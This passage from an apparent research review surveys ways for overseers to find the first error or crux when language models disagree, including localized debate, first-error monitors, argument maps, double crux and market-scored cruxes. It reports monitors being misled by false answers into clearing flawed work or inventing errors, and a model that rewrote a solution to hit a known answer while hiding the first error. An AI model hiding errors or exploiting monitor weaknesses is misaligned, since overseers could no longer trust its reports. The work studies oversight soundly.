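| 3. The 2nd Baronet was the son of Paul Gore, who was the son of the 1st Baronet | 3. So the grandfather is the 2nd Baronet | 3. The 2nd Baronet's father was Paul Gore |
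| 4. So the grandfather is the 1st Baronet | | 4. Paul Gore's father was the 1st Baronet |
| | | 5. So the grandfather is the 1st Baronet |

Copy 2 was right, and the other two went two generations too far. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong man. Comparing the lists row by row would have stopped at step 3, where copies 1 and 3 give true facts about the family. The system instead identified each copy's conclusion about the grandfather, which was step 4 for copy 1, step 3 for copy 2 and step 5 for copy 3. After one round of debate, all three copies agreed on the 2nd Baronet.

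Checking that the quotations exist probably did little here. The passages the model quoted in support of the right answer also mention Paul Gore and the 1st Baronet, so the same quotations could have accompanied the wrong answer. The check is easy, but it doesn't show that the claim follows from the quotation.

In a second example, the copies disagreed about where the band Buck-Tick come from. One answered Fujioka, a city in Japan, and two answered Japan. Both answers are true, but only the city matched the answer key. The system named step 1 in all three lists as the source of the conflict, although step 1 in one list was about a Canadian singer. The copies still settled on Fujioka, so a system can get the answer right after pointing to the wrong step. Gao and colleagues measured only how often the answers were right.

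They tested ten open models on four sets of questions. For each model, they compared localized debate with the best of five conventional methods, which included a single solution, a majority vote and ordinary debate. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

| Model family | Gain by model size (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 5.1; 14B: 2.3; 32B: 1.9 |
| Qwen3 | 8B: 2.7; 14B: 3.0; 32B: 1.3 |
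| Qwen3.5 | 4B: 6.5; 9B: 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 1.8; 12B: 2.2 |

Localized debate won in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, tied in one and lost in three. It did best on MuSiQue, whose questions link up to four facts. There it beat the best conventional method with every model, by 1.2 to 7.2 points. That fits the idea that finding an early conflict helps most when an error can carry through more steps. But the gains tend to be smaller with larger models, and the largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to frontier models. Gao and colleagues also switched off the extended thinking mode of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

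The test of the guard used only the questions on which it had rejected at least one claim. On average, the system answered 56.0% of these correctly with the guard, 49.4% when it accepted any explicit claim without checking the evidence, and 48.4% when it accepted everything. A majority vote is therefore a better fallback than an unsupported repair. The test doesn't show how many bad claims the guard let through.

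The design also has limits. All three copies share one base model, which also extracts the steps, finds the conflict and writes the repair, so one misconception can affect every stage. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, graded the answers. The system also treats every argument as a chain, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge is too simple for much real reasoning.

Gao and colleagues don't give token counts, so it is also unclear whether localized debate uses less computing than ordinary debate. The ordinary debate in the comparison takes nine calls to the model. A localized debate that ends after one cycle takes at least 11: three answers, one search for the conflict, three replies, one resolution and three new answers. Splitting the answers into steps adds more calls. Localized debate might still use less computing because its local replies are shorter.

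### Finding the first error in a single solution

Two solutions can diverge without either being wrong, and they can also contain the same error. In either case, software can check the steps of a formal proof, but a person or another model has to read and judge steps written in prose.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how well models find the first false step in solutions with mistakes that other models made naturally. They collected 237 numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models acted as monitors. Each read a solution, said whether it contained an error, and named the first false step.

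When the monitors weren't given the correct answer, they flagged an average of 62% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 34% of the sound ones. They correctly identified the faulty step in only 26% of the flawed solutions. The monitors varied widely in how well they told flawed solutions from sound ones. Fable 5 scored 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 53%, where guessing would score 50%.

People also disagree about which step is the first false step. In a pilot study, six annotators marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. For the main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two AI models. When both labels named a step, it was the same step 51% of the time, compared with 15% for random choice. The lead author settled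 the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

The monitors therefore scored low partly because the labels were uncertain. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI debate and the final label all gave the same step, the monitors found it 38% of the time. Accepting a neighboring step as correct didn't change the overall result, because it also makes a correct answer by chance more likely.

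Agents that use tools leave a different kind of record, a series of searches, commands and messages. Their mistakes can be harder to undo, since an agent may already have deleted a file or sent an email. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 such records, in which experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration, such as opening a web page that turns out to be missing. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

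The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but scored only 65.8% on finding the first error. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake leads to many later ones, and that the later ones are easier to spot than the one that started them. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 38.9% on first errors. These first-error scores aren't comparable with the 26% for physics, because they also count clean records in which the model correctly found no error.

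In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026), models' own confidence was almost useless for finding the first wrong step in their solutions. The study measured how well confidence scores separated first errors from correct steps for three models, using questions that link several facts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models' own estimates of whether a step was true scored 0.51 to 0.52, and a second measure of confidence scored below chance for all three models, at 0.30 to 0.49.

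### Where an error begins and where it shows

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* proposes a way to trace a visible error back to its source. The method checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it can support the next step. If a step follows but can't support the next one, the method splits that part of the reasoning into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, repairs each one separately, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.

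The method helps most when an error can affect many later steps. In a structured arithmetic task with Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 98% on the smallest problems, slightly below the 99% scored by a method that only looks backwards. On the largest problems, it scored 57%, compared with 47% for the other method. In medical reasoning with planted errors, it found the source in 27% to 42% of the flawed solutions, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 34% for the backward-looking method.

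It also raised more false alarms in the medical test. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, it passed 71% of sound solutions, compared with 82% for the backward-looking method. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much work a false alarm creates. One about an exchange rate takes a minute to clear up, but one about a diagnosis may take a specialist an hour.

Srivatsa and colleagues found that when a pupil had misunderstood the question, models tended to place the mistake well after it happened. They were as likely to place arithmetic slips too early as too late. The hospital's misread number of machines, like a misunderstood question, is easy to place too late because every later step is consistent with it.

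### False steps that don't change the answer

The first false step may not be the one that made the answer wrong, and sometimes the answer is correct despite the error. In the physics study, 24 solutions contained an error but still reached the correct answer. In eight, the model made the error while exploring an idea or repaired it later. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip too small to affect the result. Only two had a serious failure in the argument for the answer.

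One of those two concerned the direction a resonance frequency moves when a violin has a mute on its bridge. The model answered "down", but its reasoning was about amplitude, a different quantity. The mute's added mass does lower the frequency, so the answer was right by luck.

Agents also make mistakes that don't stop them from succeeding. On one set of research questions, annotators marked 14% of the steps in successful runs as wrong.

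A debater can win an argument about a false step without showing that the opponent's answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false step rather than the most damaging one, because deciding which step did the damage takes a second, less reliable judgement. Instructions to models can confuse these two kinds of step. A prompt in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) asks a model for the step "where a key decision or action derailed the reasoning", but also tells it to stop at the first step it can't justify, which may be an earlier and harmless one.

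An overseer can test whether an error matters by correcting it and having the model redo everything that follows. If the answer stays the same, the error wasn't a crux. Models vary from run to run, so this takes several attempts, and comparing many rollouts shows more clearly which claims go with which answers. Localized debate includes a crude version of this test. The copies rewrite all their later steps after each repair, so if the first conflict was harmless, their answers will probably still differ and the system will move on to the next conflict.

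### How much a second solution helps

Teachers often mark work by comparing it with a model solution. Srivatsa and colleagues tested whether this helps language models find the first wrong step in pupils' mathematics. In one condition, the model saw the reference solution. In another, it first used the reference to rewrite the pupil's solution, keeping the pupil's method and correcting the errors, and then compared the original with the corrected version. The results on the harder of two datasets, where random guessing scored 9.5%, were:

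| Model | Pupil's solution only | With reference solution | With corrected pupil's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. A reference solution helped more when its steps lined up with the pupil's, and this alignment predicted success better than any other feature Srivatsa and colleagues examined. Whether the model could solve the problem itself made little difference.

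The exception was Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialized in mathematics. It often left the pupil's first error in its rewrite and added false steps later to reach the right final answer. A model that rewrites a solution to match a known answer can therefore hide the first error.

An overseer with two conflicting solutions could apply this idea by asking one model to rewrite its solution in the other's layout, changing only the steps it disputes. The first change would then be the first diverging step. Srivatsa and colleagues didn't test this, and their models had the correct solution to work from, whereas in a dispute nobody knows which solution is correct.

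When Yeadon and colleagues gave the monitors the correct answer in the physics study, the monitors found the exact step in 38% of flawed solutions, up from 26%. But there was no sign that they caught more errors in solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. With the correct answer, the monitors also flagged later steps than they did without it, which would fit working backwards from a wrong final answer.

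Next, the team gave seven monitors false answers that it described as known to be correct. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the flawed solutions than when they had the true answer, and they did worse than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact false step when it had no answer. When given the false answer, it declared the solution free of errors in 98 of those cases.

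The reverse test is closer to a dispute between two models. The team took sound solutions and presented another model's wrong answer to the same question as the correct one. The rate at which the monitor flagged errors rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, it marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, although the labels showed no error there. A checker that relies on the wrong side's answer can therefore report a specific and convincing first error in a solution that has none. False answers also misled strong monitors.

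### Solving the question again

If knowing a disputed answer distorts a checker's judgement, the overseer could withhold the answers and ask other models to solve the question from the beginning. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) describes a system called DIA that works this way. DIA compares an answer that one model was confident of partway through its reasoning with that model's final answer. If they match, it returns that answer. If they differ, three other models solve the question without seeing either answer. DIA counts their support for each candidate, and if at least two agree on a third answer, it returns that one.

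The model that changed its answer is poor at judging which of its two answers is right. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B to choose between its earlier and final answers, and it chose the final one in more than 95% of cases. On MuSR, a set of narrative puzzles, it never chose the earlier answer when only that one was right.

On average over seven sets of questions, the system did better than a single solution and than two arrangements of four models:

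| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Tokens | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.8% | 1.0 | 72.5% | 1.0 |
| Four models answer, read each other's responses, revise and vote | 72.6% | 3.8 | 74.0% | 3.7 |
| Four models answer and the base model picks one | 71.5% | 3.3 | 72.9% | 3.2 |
| Other models solve afresh after a conflict | 73.8% | 2.7 | 75.0% | 2.6 |

The token columns show usage as a multiple of the single solution's. DIA's 2.6 times seems high, since the other models stepped in on only about 17% of the questions. Having four models and a judge work on every question uses little more than three times the tokens, so much of DIA's usage probably comes from extracting the early answers that reveal a conflict. The columns also count a token from a large outside model the same as one from Qwen3-4B, which understates the real expense.

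Shen and Yao also had the same three outside models read both lines of reasoning and vote for one, which can be compared fairly directly with having them solve the question afresh. On MuSR, the published percentages correspond to 43 conflicts, and one of the two candidate answers was right in 34 of them. The outside models picked the right answer 16 times when they compared the full reasoning and reached it 24 times when they solved the question afresh. Always keeping the final answer would also have given 16 right answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, there were 61 conflicts. Comparing the reasoning gave 30 right answers, and solving afresh gave about 39.

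Length was part of the problem. In over 90% of conflicts, the outside models preferred the reasoning behind the final answer, which was longer. When Qwen3-8B cut both sides to summaries of similar length, the preference weakened, but accuracy rose only slightly on MuSR and fell on MMLU-Pro. The outside models had to choose between whole lines of reasoning, rather than being shown the first conflict and asked to settle only that. The result therefore counts against comparing everything at once but does not test localized debate.

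When three copies of Qwen3-8B replaced the outside models as solvers, accuracy on the conflicts fell from 54.7% to 24.5% on MuSiQue and from 53.9% to 19.2% on a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Shen and Yao attribute this to errors that the copies share. But at least some of the outside models are much larger than Qwen3-8B, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of ability.

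Both research teams tested Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA:

| Method | MuSiQue: one solution | MuSiQue: with the method | 2Wiki: one solution | 2Wiki: with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localized debate | 54.6% | 63.4% | 79.6% | 83.2% |
| Solving afresh (DIA) | 64.0% | 68.7% | 86.5% | 89.0% |

Localized debate added more points, without help from other models, but solving afresh started and finished higher. The starting points differ because Gao and colleagues turned off the thinking mode while Shen and Yao let the model reason at length, and the two teams also used different graders. The data don't show which method is more accurate. DIA used 2.9 times the tokens of a single solution on MuSiQue and 2.5 times on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and there is no comparable figure for localized debate.

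Solving the question afresh also requires models that can answer all of it, and the overseer has to take the result on trust. If three new models estimated the hospital's costs and two got 2.25 million euros, the clerk would have a reason to prefer estimate A but would not know why estimate B was higher. A search for the first diverging step might point to the wrong row, but if it pointed to the exchange rate, the clerk could look the rate up.

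## How is a crux found when an argument is not a chain of steps?

Searching for the first step where two arguments differ works only if the steps have a fixed order. The steps in the hospital's cost estimates did, but many decisions depend on several reasons that have no set order. Suppose the hospital group can afford its scanners and asks two models whether to buy them this year or wait. One recommends buying because prices will rise, and the other recommends waiting because a better machine is coming. Neither reason comes before the other, so the overseer can't read from the top and stop at the first difference, and has to find out which reasons the recommendations depend on.

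### Double crux

Duncan Sabien described a technique for doing this with people in a 2016 post for CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning at workshops. It has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. Two people can also disagree about confidence, for instance if one thinks a claim is 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. Make it specific. Whether you should have said hello to Steve yesterday is easier to discuss than whether you should be more outgoing.
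3. Look for a double crux. Each person works out alone what would change their own mind, and then they compare lists.
4. Test it. Each person imagines that the crux has been settled against them and asks whether they would really change sides.
5. Repeat the search on the crux itself, until there is something to look up or measure.

The post's example is whether middle school pupils should wear uniforms. Ann is in favor and Ben is against. Ann believes that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor pupils can no longer judge each other by their clothes. Ben thinks they don't. If Ann would stop supporting uniforms on learning that they have no such effect, and Ben would stop opposing them on learning that they do, they have found a double crux. Class distinctions are hard to measure, so Ann and Ben look for a crux that is easier to check. They might agree that the effect, if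 it exists, should show up as less teasing about clothes in schools that have introduced uniforms, and a survey of pupils could settle whether it does.

In the version in CFAR's handbook, published on LessWrong, the exercise succeeds once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if nobody has checked the facts yet. Ann and Ben would agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms have the effect, and shouldn't if they don't. This meets the fourth condition for narrowing, that both sides accept in advance what follows from each result.

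There is little evidence that the technique works. According to the handbook, it "has yet to receive formal study". At workshops, 124 people tried it in pairs for about 20 minutes, then filled in a short survey. The 49% who said they had found a double crux rated the value of the conversation at 8.1 out of 10 on average. The others rated it at 7.6, so much of the benefit may have come from having a friendly, careful conversation rather than from finding the crux. The survey didn't include pairs who simply talked, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

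There may also be no double crux. Ben might oppose uniforms because of the expense, the loss of self-expression and his doubts about the benefits, and keep his view even if he gave up any one of these reasons. The CFAR post mentions people who each have about eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough, and advises them to say so and carry on. If it takes five of the eight to change the conclusion, the fractional block sensitivity is 8/5, or 1.6. Such a belief is easy to test by checking a few of its reasons at random, and searching for one decisive reason would waste time.

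Sometimes a point is a crux for only one side. If only Ann's view depends on the effect on class distinctions, a finding against her ends the dispute, but a finding in her favor doesn't change Ben's view.

The technique also depends on cooperation. People who want to win an argument have a reason to hide what their view depends on, and so does a model trained to win debates. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by giving both models the goal of finding the right answer and letting each change its answer.

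### A map of six claims

An argument map shows each claim as a node and links claims that support or attack each other. Here is an invented map of the hospital's decision. The conclusion, "buy this year", is the sixth node.

| Claim | Link | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Waiting lists are growing | supports buying | 1 | true | true |
| 2. Prices will rise next year | supports buying | 2 | true | false |
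| 3. A better machine will be on sale within a year | attacks buying | 4 | false | true |
| 4. Its maker has announced a spring launch | supports claim 3 | | true | true |
| 5. The regulator has refused to approve it | attacks claim 3 | | true | false |

Claim 3 holds if claim 4 is true and claim 5 is false. The hospital should buy if the true claims in favor have a greater total weight than the true claims against. Model A recommends buying because it finds a total weight of 3 in favor and 0 against. Model B finds 1 in favor and 4 against, so it recommends waiting.

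You can find the claims a recommendation depends on by changing one claim at a time in each model's map, keeping the others fixed, and working out the result again.

| Claim changed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 against 0: buy | 0 against 4: wait |
| 2 | 1 against 0: buy | 3 against 4: wait |
| 4 | 3 against 0: buy | 1 against 0: **buy** |
| 5 | 3 against 4: **wait** | 1 against 0: **buy** |

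Claim 5 is a double crux, and the overseer can settle it by checking the regulator's register. The models also disagree about next year's prices, but neither would change its recommendation if it turned out to be wrong about them, so paying for a price forecast would waste money. They disagree about claim 3 only because they disagree about claim 5, so the overseer doesn't need to check claim 3 separately.

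Claim 4 isn't a crux, because neither model disputes it. But model B's recommendation depends on it, and if both models have misread an old press release, the hospital could wait for a machine that isn't coming. Unlike a plain comparison of the two arguments, a map can show the overseer which undisputed claims are worth checking.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If the better machine had a weight of 2 instead of 4, model A would change its advice to buy only after losing both claim 2 and claim 5, while model B would change its advice after losing either. Two models could agree on all five claims and still give different advice because one gives the better machine a weight of 2 and the other 4. No register could settle that disagreement, because it is about how much a better machine matters to the hospital.

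Models can also disagree about the links between arguments, that is, how one argument bears on another. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025), two agents with separate maps can disagree in this way as they exchange arguments to resolve a conflict over a claim. In the hospital's case, one model might treat the growing waiting lists as a reason to buy at once, and another as a reason to wait for a faster machine.

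Testing single claims is quick even on a large map, but testing combinations is not. A map with 30 separate claims allows 30 single changes, 435 pairs and over a billion combinations in all.

### Mapping a debate from transcripts

The models in the hospital example supplied their claims in a table, but real arguments come as prose or speech, so somebody has to extract the map. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) had language models extract maps from opinions about the risks of AI. The opinions came from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

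Their system, PEEL, gives each task to two models, DeepSeek and Claude. A third, GPT-4.1, compares both outputs with the source text and writes the final version. For each opinion, the system extracts the conclusion, the premises and the way the premises combine. It also sorts the premises into five types:

- factual: what is true now
- forecast: what will be true
- causal: what leads to what
- definitional: what a word means or what counts as an example of it
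- evaluative: what is good or bad

This produced 1,943 conclusions, with a median of five premises each. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated, and the models filled it in on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated but only about 9% of their factual ones. Comparing only what people say would therefore miss many of the value judgements behind it.

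A model can invent things when it fills gaps. Two human reviewers read 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing made up, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. This is good evidence that the extraction is reliable, but it doesn't cover the comparisons that follow.

Koçak and colleagues then took three topics (existential risk, jobs and human relationships) and paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models handled each pair in three steps:

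1. They asked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, there was no conflict and the comparison stopped.
2. They looked for divergences, meaning places where the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same thing, and traced each to the most specific premise or combination of premises.
3. They asked of each divergence whether it would disappear if another were settled. If so, it was derivative. Otherwise it was a root.

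| Topic | Pairs compared | Pairs in conflict | Divergences | Roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 7,526 (82.0%) | 19,499 | 12,761 |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 869 (36.9%) | 1,581 | 1,187 |
| Relationships | 1,030 | 265 (25.7%) | 444 | 361 |

The first step removed a surprising number of pairs. On relationships, about three quarters of the optimist-pessimist pairs didn't contradict each other. The pairs that did conflict averaged 1.7 roots on existential risk and 1.4 on each of the other topics, so most of these disputes depend on very few points.

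One pair consists of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun, who thinks that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently. The models found seven divergences between them, three of which were roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Can a large number of good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (causal)
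- Does the history of countermeasures to new technologies apply to risks that allow no second chance? (factual)

The other four depended on the first. In the hospital's map, the dispute over claim 3 depended on claim 5 in the same way.

However, a root isn't necessarily a crux. A divergence is a root if settling another divergence wouldn't remove it, but settling a root might not change anyone's conclusion. LeCun supports his conclusion with three parallel lines of argument, and the history of countermeasures belongs to only one of them, so he could concede that point and keep his conclusion. An overseer using such a system would still have to change each root and check whether the conclusion changes, as with the hospital's map.

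The next table shows the share of roots that depended on each type of premise. The figures in brackets show how common each type was among all the premises in the two arguments.

| Premise type | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |

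Speakers on both sides constantly relied on facts but seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed about causes on every topic, and about forecasts on the first two topics. An earlier project in which opposing experts debated AI risk for months reached a similar conclusion.

Values were seldom the root of disagreements about existential risk or jobs. Evaluative premises made up 11.1% of the roots on existential risk and 6.7% on jobs, in both cases less than their share of all premises. On relationships, they made up 33.4% of the roots and 25.6% of the premises, but this debate was small enough that the difference could be chance. In a typical pair from that debate, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the evidence from Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, that they reduce loneliness, but he questions whether a benefit from an artificial partner is the kind that matters.

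This is discouraging for an overseer, because these speakers were least likely to disagree about current facts, which are usually the easiest premises to check. A forecast can be settled by waiting, and a causal claim may need years of research.

The thousands of pairs are also less evidence than they seem, because the 9,182 on existential risk come from just 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. They also point out that the speakers in a pair may never have talked to each other, and that a real conversation might resolve some divergences and create new ones.

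### Asking a model for its cruxes in advance

Extracting and comparing finished arguments takes many calls to a model. It would be much simpler to ask a model at the start what its answer will depend on. Reber and colleagues tested whether this works.

They count a sub-question as a crux only if a model's rollouts disagree on it, so an important question may not be a crux. One of their examples is whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. The airline's cash reserves matter, but if every rollout assesses them the same way, they don't explain why the forecasts differ. The importance of a rival's recent bankruptcy is a crux if the rollouts differ on it.

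Reber and colleagues compared three ways of finding cruxes:

- In advance: the model predicts which questions its forecasts will disagree on, before it sees any of them.
- From one rollout: the model reads one finished forecast and lists the cruxes in its reasoning.
- From many rollouts: the model reads two finished forecasts at a time and lists the factual questions on which they take different sides. It does this for every pair.

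They used two sets of forecasts, all made in February and March 2026, before anyone knew the outcomes. One covered 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts per game. The other covered 15 questions about politics, economics and science on Metaculus, a forecasting site, with about 30 forecasts per question.

To compare two methods, they pooled up to 25 cruxes from each. A scoring model judged which cruxes were the same question in different words, and they grouped the cruxes accordingly. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both methods.

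This number is hard to read by itself, because a crux that resembles no other forms a group of one, and such a group can never contain both kinds. Reber and colleagues therefore kept the groups as they were, shuffled the labels that showed which method each crux came from, and calculated the overlap again. With 25 cruxes from each method, a group of $c$ cruxes contains both kinds after shuffling with probability

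$$1 - 2\,\frac{\binom{25}{c}}{\binom{50}{c}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that all $c$ cruxes come from one particular method. The result is 0 for a group of one, 51% for a group of two and 95% for a group of five. If two methods produced the same sorts of question, their real overlap should be close to the shuffled overlap.

| Forecasts | Cruxes compared with those from many rollouts | Overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
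|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball | from one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus | named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus | from one rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes named in advance matched those from many rollouts far less often than shuffled ones did in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus questions. This means that the two lists were about systematically different things, not that a model would do better by naming questions at random. When Reber and colleagues split the rollout list in half for the basketball games, the halves overlapped 3.4 times as much as the two methods did, so the rollout cruxes were not simply too varied to match anything.

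A single rollout did better. On Metaculus, its cruxes were about as close to the full list from many rollouts as a random sample would be. But for basketball, only 28.6% of the cruxes on the full list had a match in the single rollout.

The number of distinct cruxes grew from four with two basketball forecasts to 28 with nine, or about 3.4 for each added forecast. This was much slower than the growth in pairs of forecasts, from 1 to 36, because the same cruxes came up repeatedly. But the number of cruxes showed no sign of levelling off, so a tenth forecast would probably have revealed more. On Metaculus, the number levelled off at about five. An overseer with only two conflicting answers should therefore expect several candidates, and would still have to work out which matters.

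### Why the predictions missed

Part of the difference is in how specific the cruxes are. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive, while one from the finished forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on March 7. Across all the games, 91% of the cruxes from many rollouts gave a specific value like this, compared with 32% of those named in advance.

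When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions, the gap between the real and the shuffled overlap shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but only because the shuffled overlap fell. The real overlap stayed at about 17% because the models were naming the wrong questions, and more precise wording didn't change that.

The design of the basketball test may explain some of this. Three scouting reports covered each team, and each forecast drew on only one. Two forecasts could therefore disagree because one report mentioned a statistic that another left out. A model that reads all the reports has little reason to expect a dispute about that statistic.

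The comparison was less fair on Metaculus, because the model that predicted the cruxes saw only the text of the question, while the forecasts were based on web searches. For Frontier Airlines, the forecasts disagreed about the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines, a competitor, and about a bankruptcy-risk score calculated from Frontier's accounts. The searches had found both, but the predicting model could have known about them only from its training. The Metaculus result therefore shows only that a model can't foresee disputes over evidence it hasn't seen. The basketball result is the better test of whether a model can anticipate its own reasoning.

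Reber and colleagues repeated the basketball test with three open models and got the same result, though the size of the gap varied. A model was also hardly better at predicting the cruxes of its own forecasts than the cruxes of another model's forecasts. But they used mostly small models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, and larger ones might do better.

The matching is also in some doubt. The team chose the instructions for the scoring model by comparing its decisions with another language model's judgements of 2,000 pairs of cruxes. The other model judged only 34 pairs to be matches, and only three of those were between cruxes from different methods. The overlap depends on matches of this kind, and three are far too few to show how well the scoring model recognizes them.

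The test's biggest limitation for an overseer is that it counts every crux equally. All nine forecasts picked the same winner in 30 of the 59 games, so the cruxes in those games were disagreements about reasons that never changed the pick. If the cruxes that the models failed to predict would hardly have moved the forecasts, missing them did little harm. Reber and colleagues don't settle whether they would have.

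### Scoring a crux by its effect on a market

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction markets to measure how much a crux matters. In these markets, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet estimates the event's probability. If a model names a good crux, the price should move when the answer to the crux becomes known.

The quantity they want to estimate is the value of information. Let $p$ be the probability of the main event, $q$ the probability that the answer to the crux is yes, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ the probabilities of the main event after a yes and after a no. Then

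$$\text{value} = H(p) - q\,H(p_1) - (1-q)\,H(p_0),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a probability of 50% and 0 for a certainty.

Suppose the main event has a probability of 50%. A crux that is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 20% has a value of 0.28 bits. A crux with only a 2% chance of a yes has a value of 0.02 bits, even if a yes would make the main event certain. An overseer with a limited budget should therefore look for points that could plausibly go either way and would also change the conclusion.

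In practice, the answer to each crux comes out only one way, so nobody can observe both $p_1$ and $p_0$. Dai and colleagues instead compare the market's average price in the 24 hours before the answer, $p$, with the average in the 24 hours after, $p'$. The score is

$$p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p}.$$

A move in the market price from 50% to 60% scores 0.029 bits. The average score over many cruxes equals the value of information if market prices are accurate probabilities and the crux caused the move in each case.

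The test covers 293 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and named one yes-or-no crux that would be settled within a given 30-day period. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found out when and how each crux was settled, and its findings agreed with human checks 92.6% of the time. A crux that nobody could settle, such as one that was too vague, scored zero.

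| Source of the crux | Average score (bits) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009–0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007–0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007–0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003–0.020 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005–0.018 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.015 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005–0.013 |
| A random hour in the period | 0.007 | 0.006–0.009 |
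| The best hour, chosen afterwards | 0.129 | 0.100–0.157 |

For a market that starts at 50%, the best model's average score corresponds to a move to about 57%. Choosing an hour at random corresponds to about 55%, and choosing the best hour to about 71%. The best hour isn't a realistic target, since the biggest moves often follow events nobody could have foreseen. But the top models are much closer to random timing than to the best hour.

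Only the first three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and Dai and colleagues didn't correct for having run eight such tests. The margins of error overlap so much that the order of the models is uncertain. But scores rose with general ability, correlating at 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, so newer models may do better. Dai and colleagues didn't test the latest models because the questions were already settled and those models might have learned the answers in training.

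The exact wording of a crux can matter as much as its subject. One question was whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of December. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When police arrested two people on October 25, the market moved sharply, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after the market had adjusted, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. In 84% of the pairs of cruxes that had nearly the same meaning and both set a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed.

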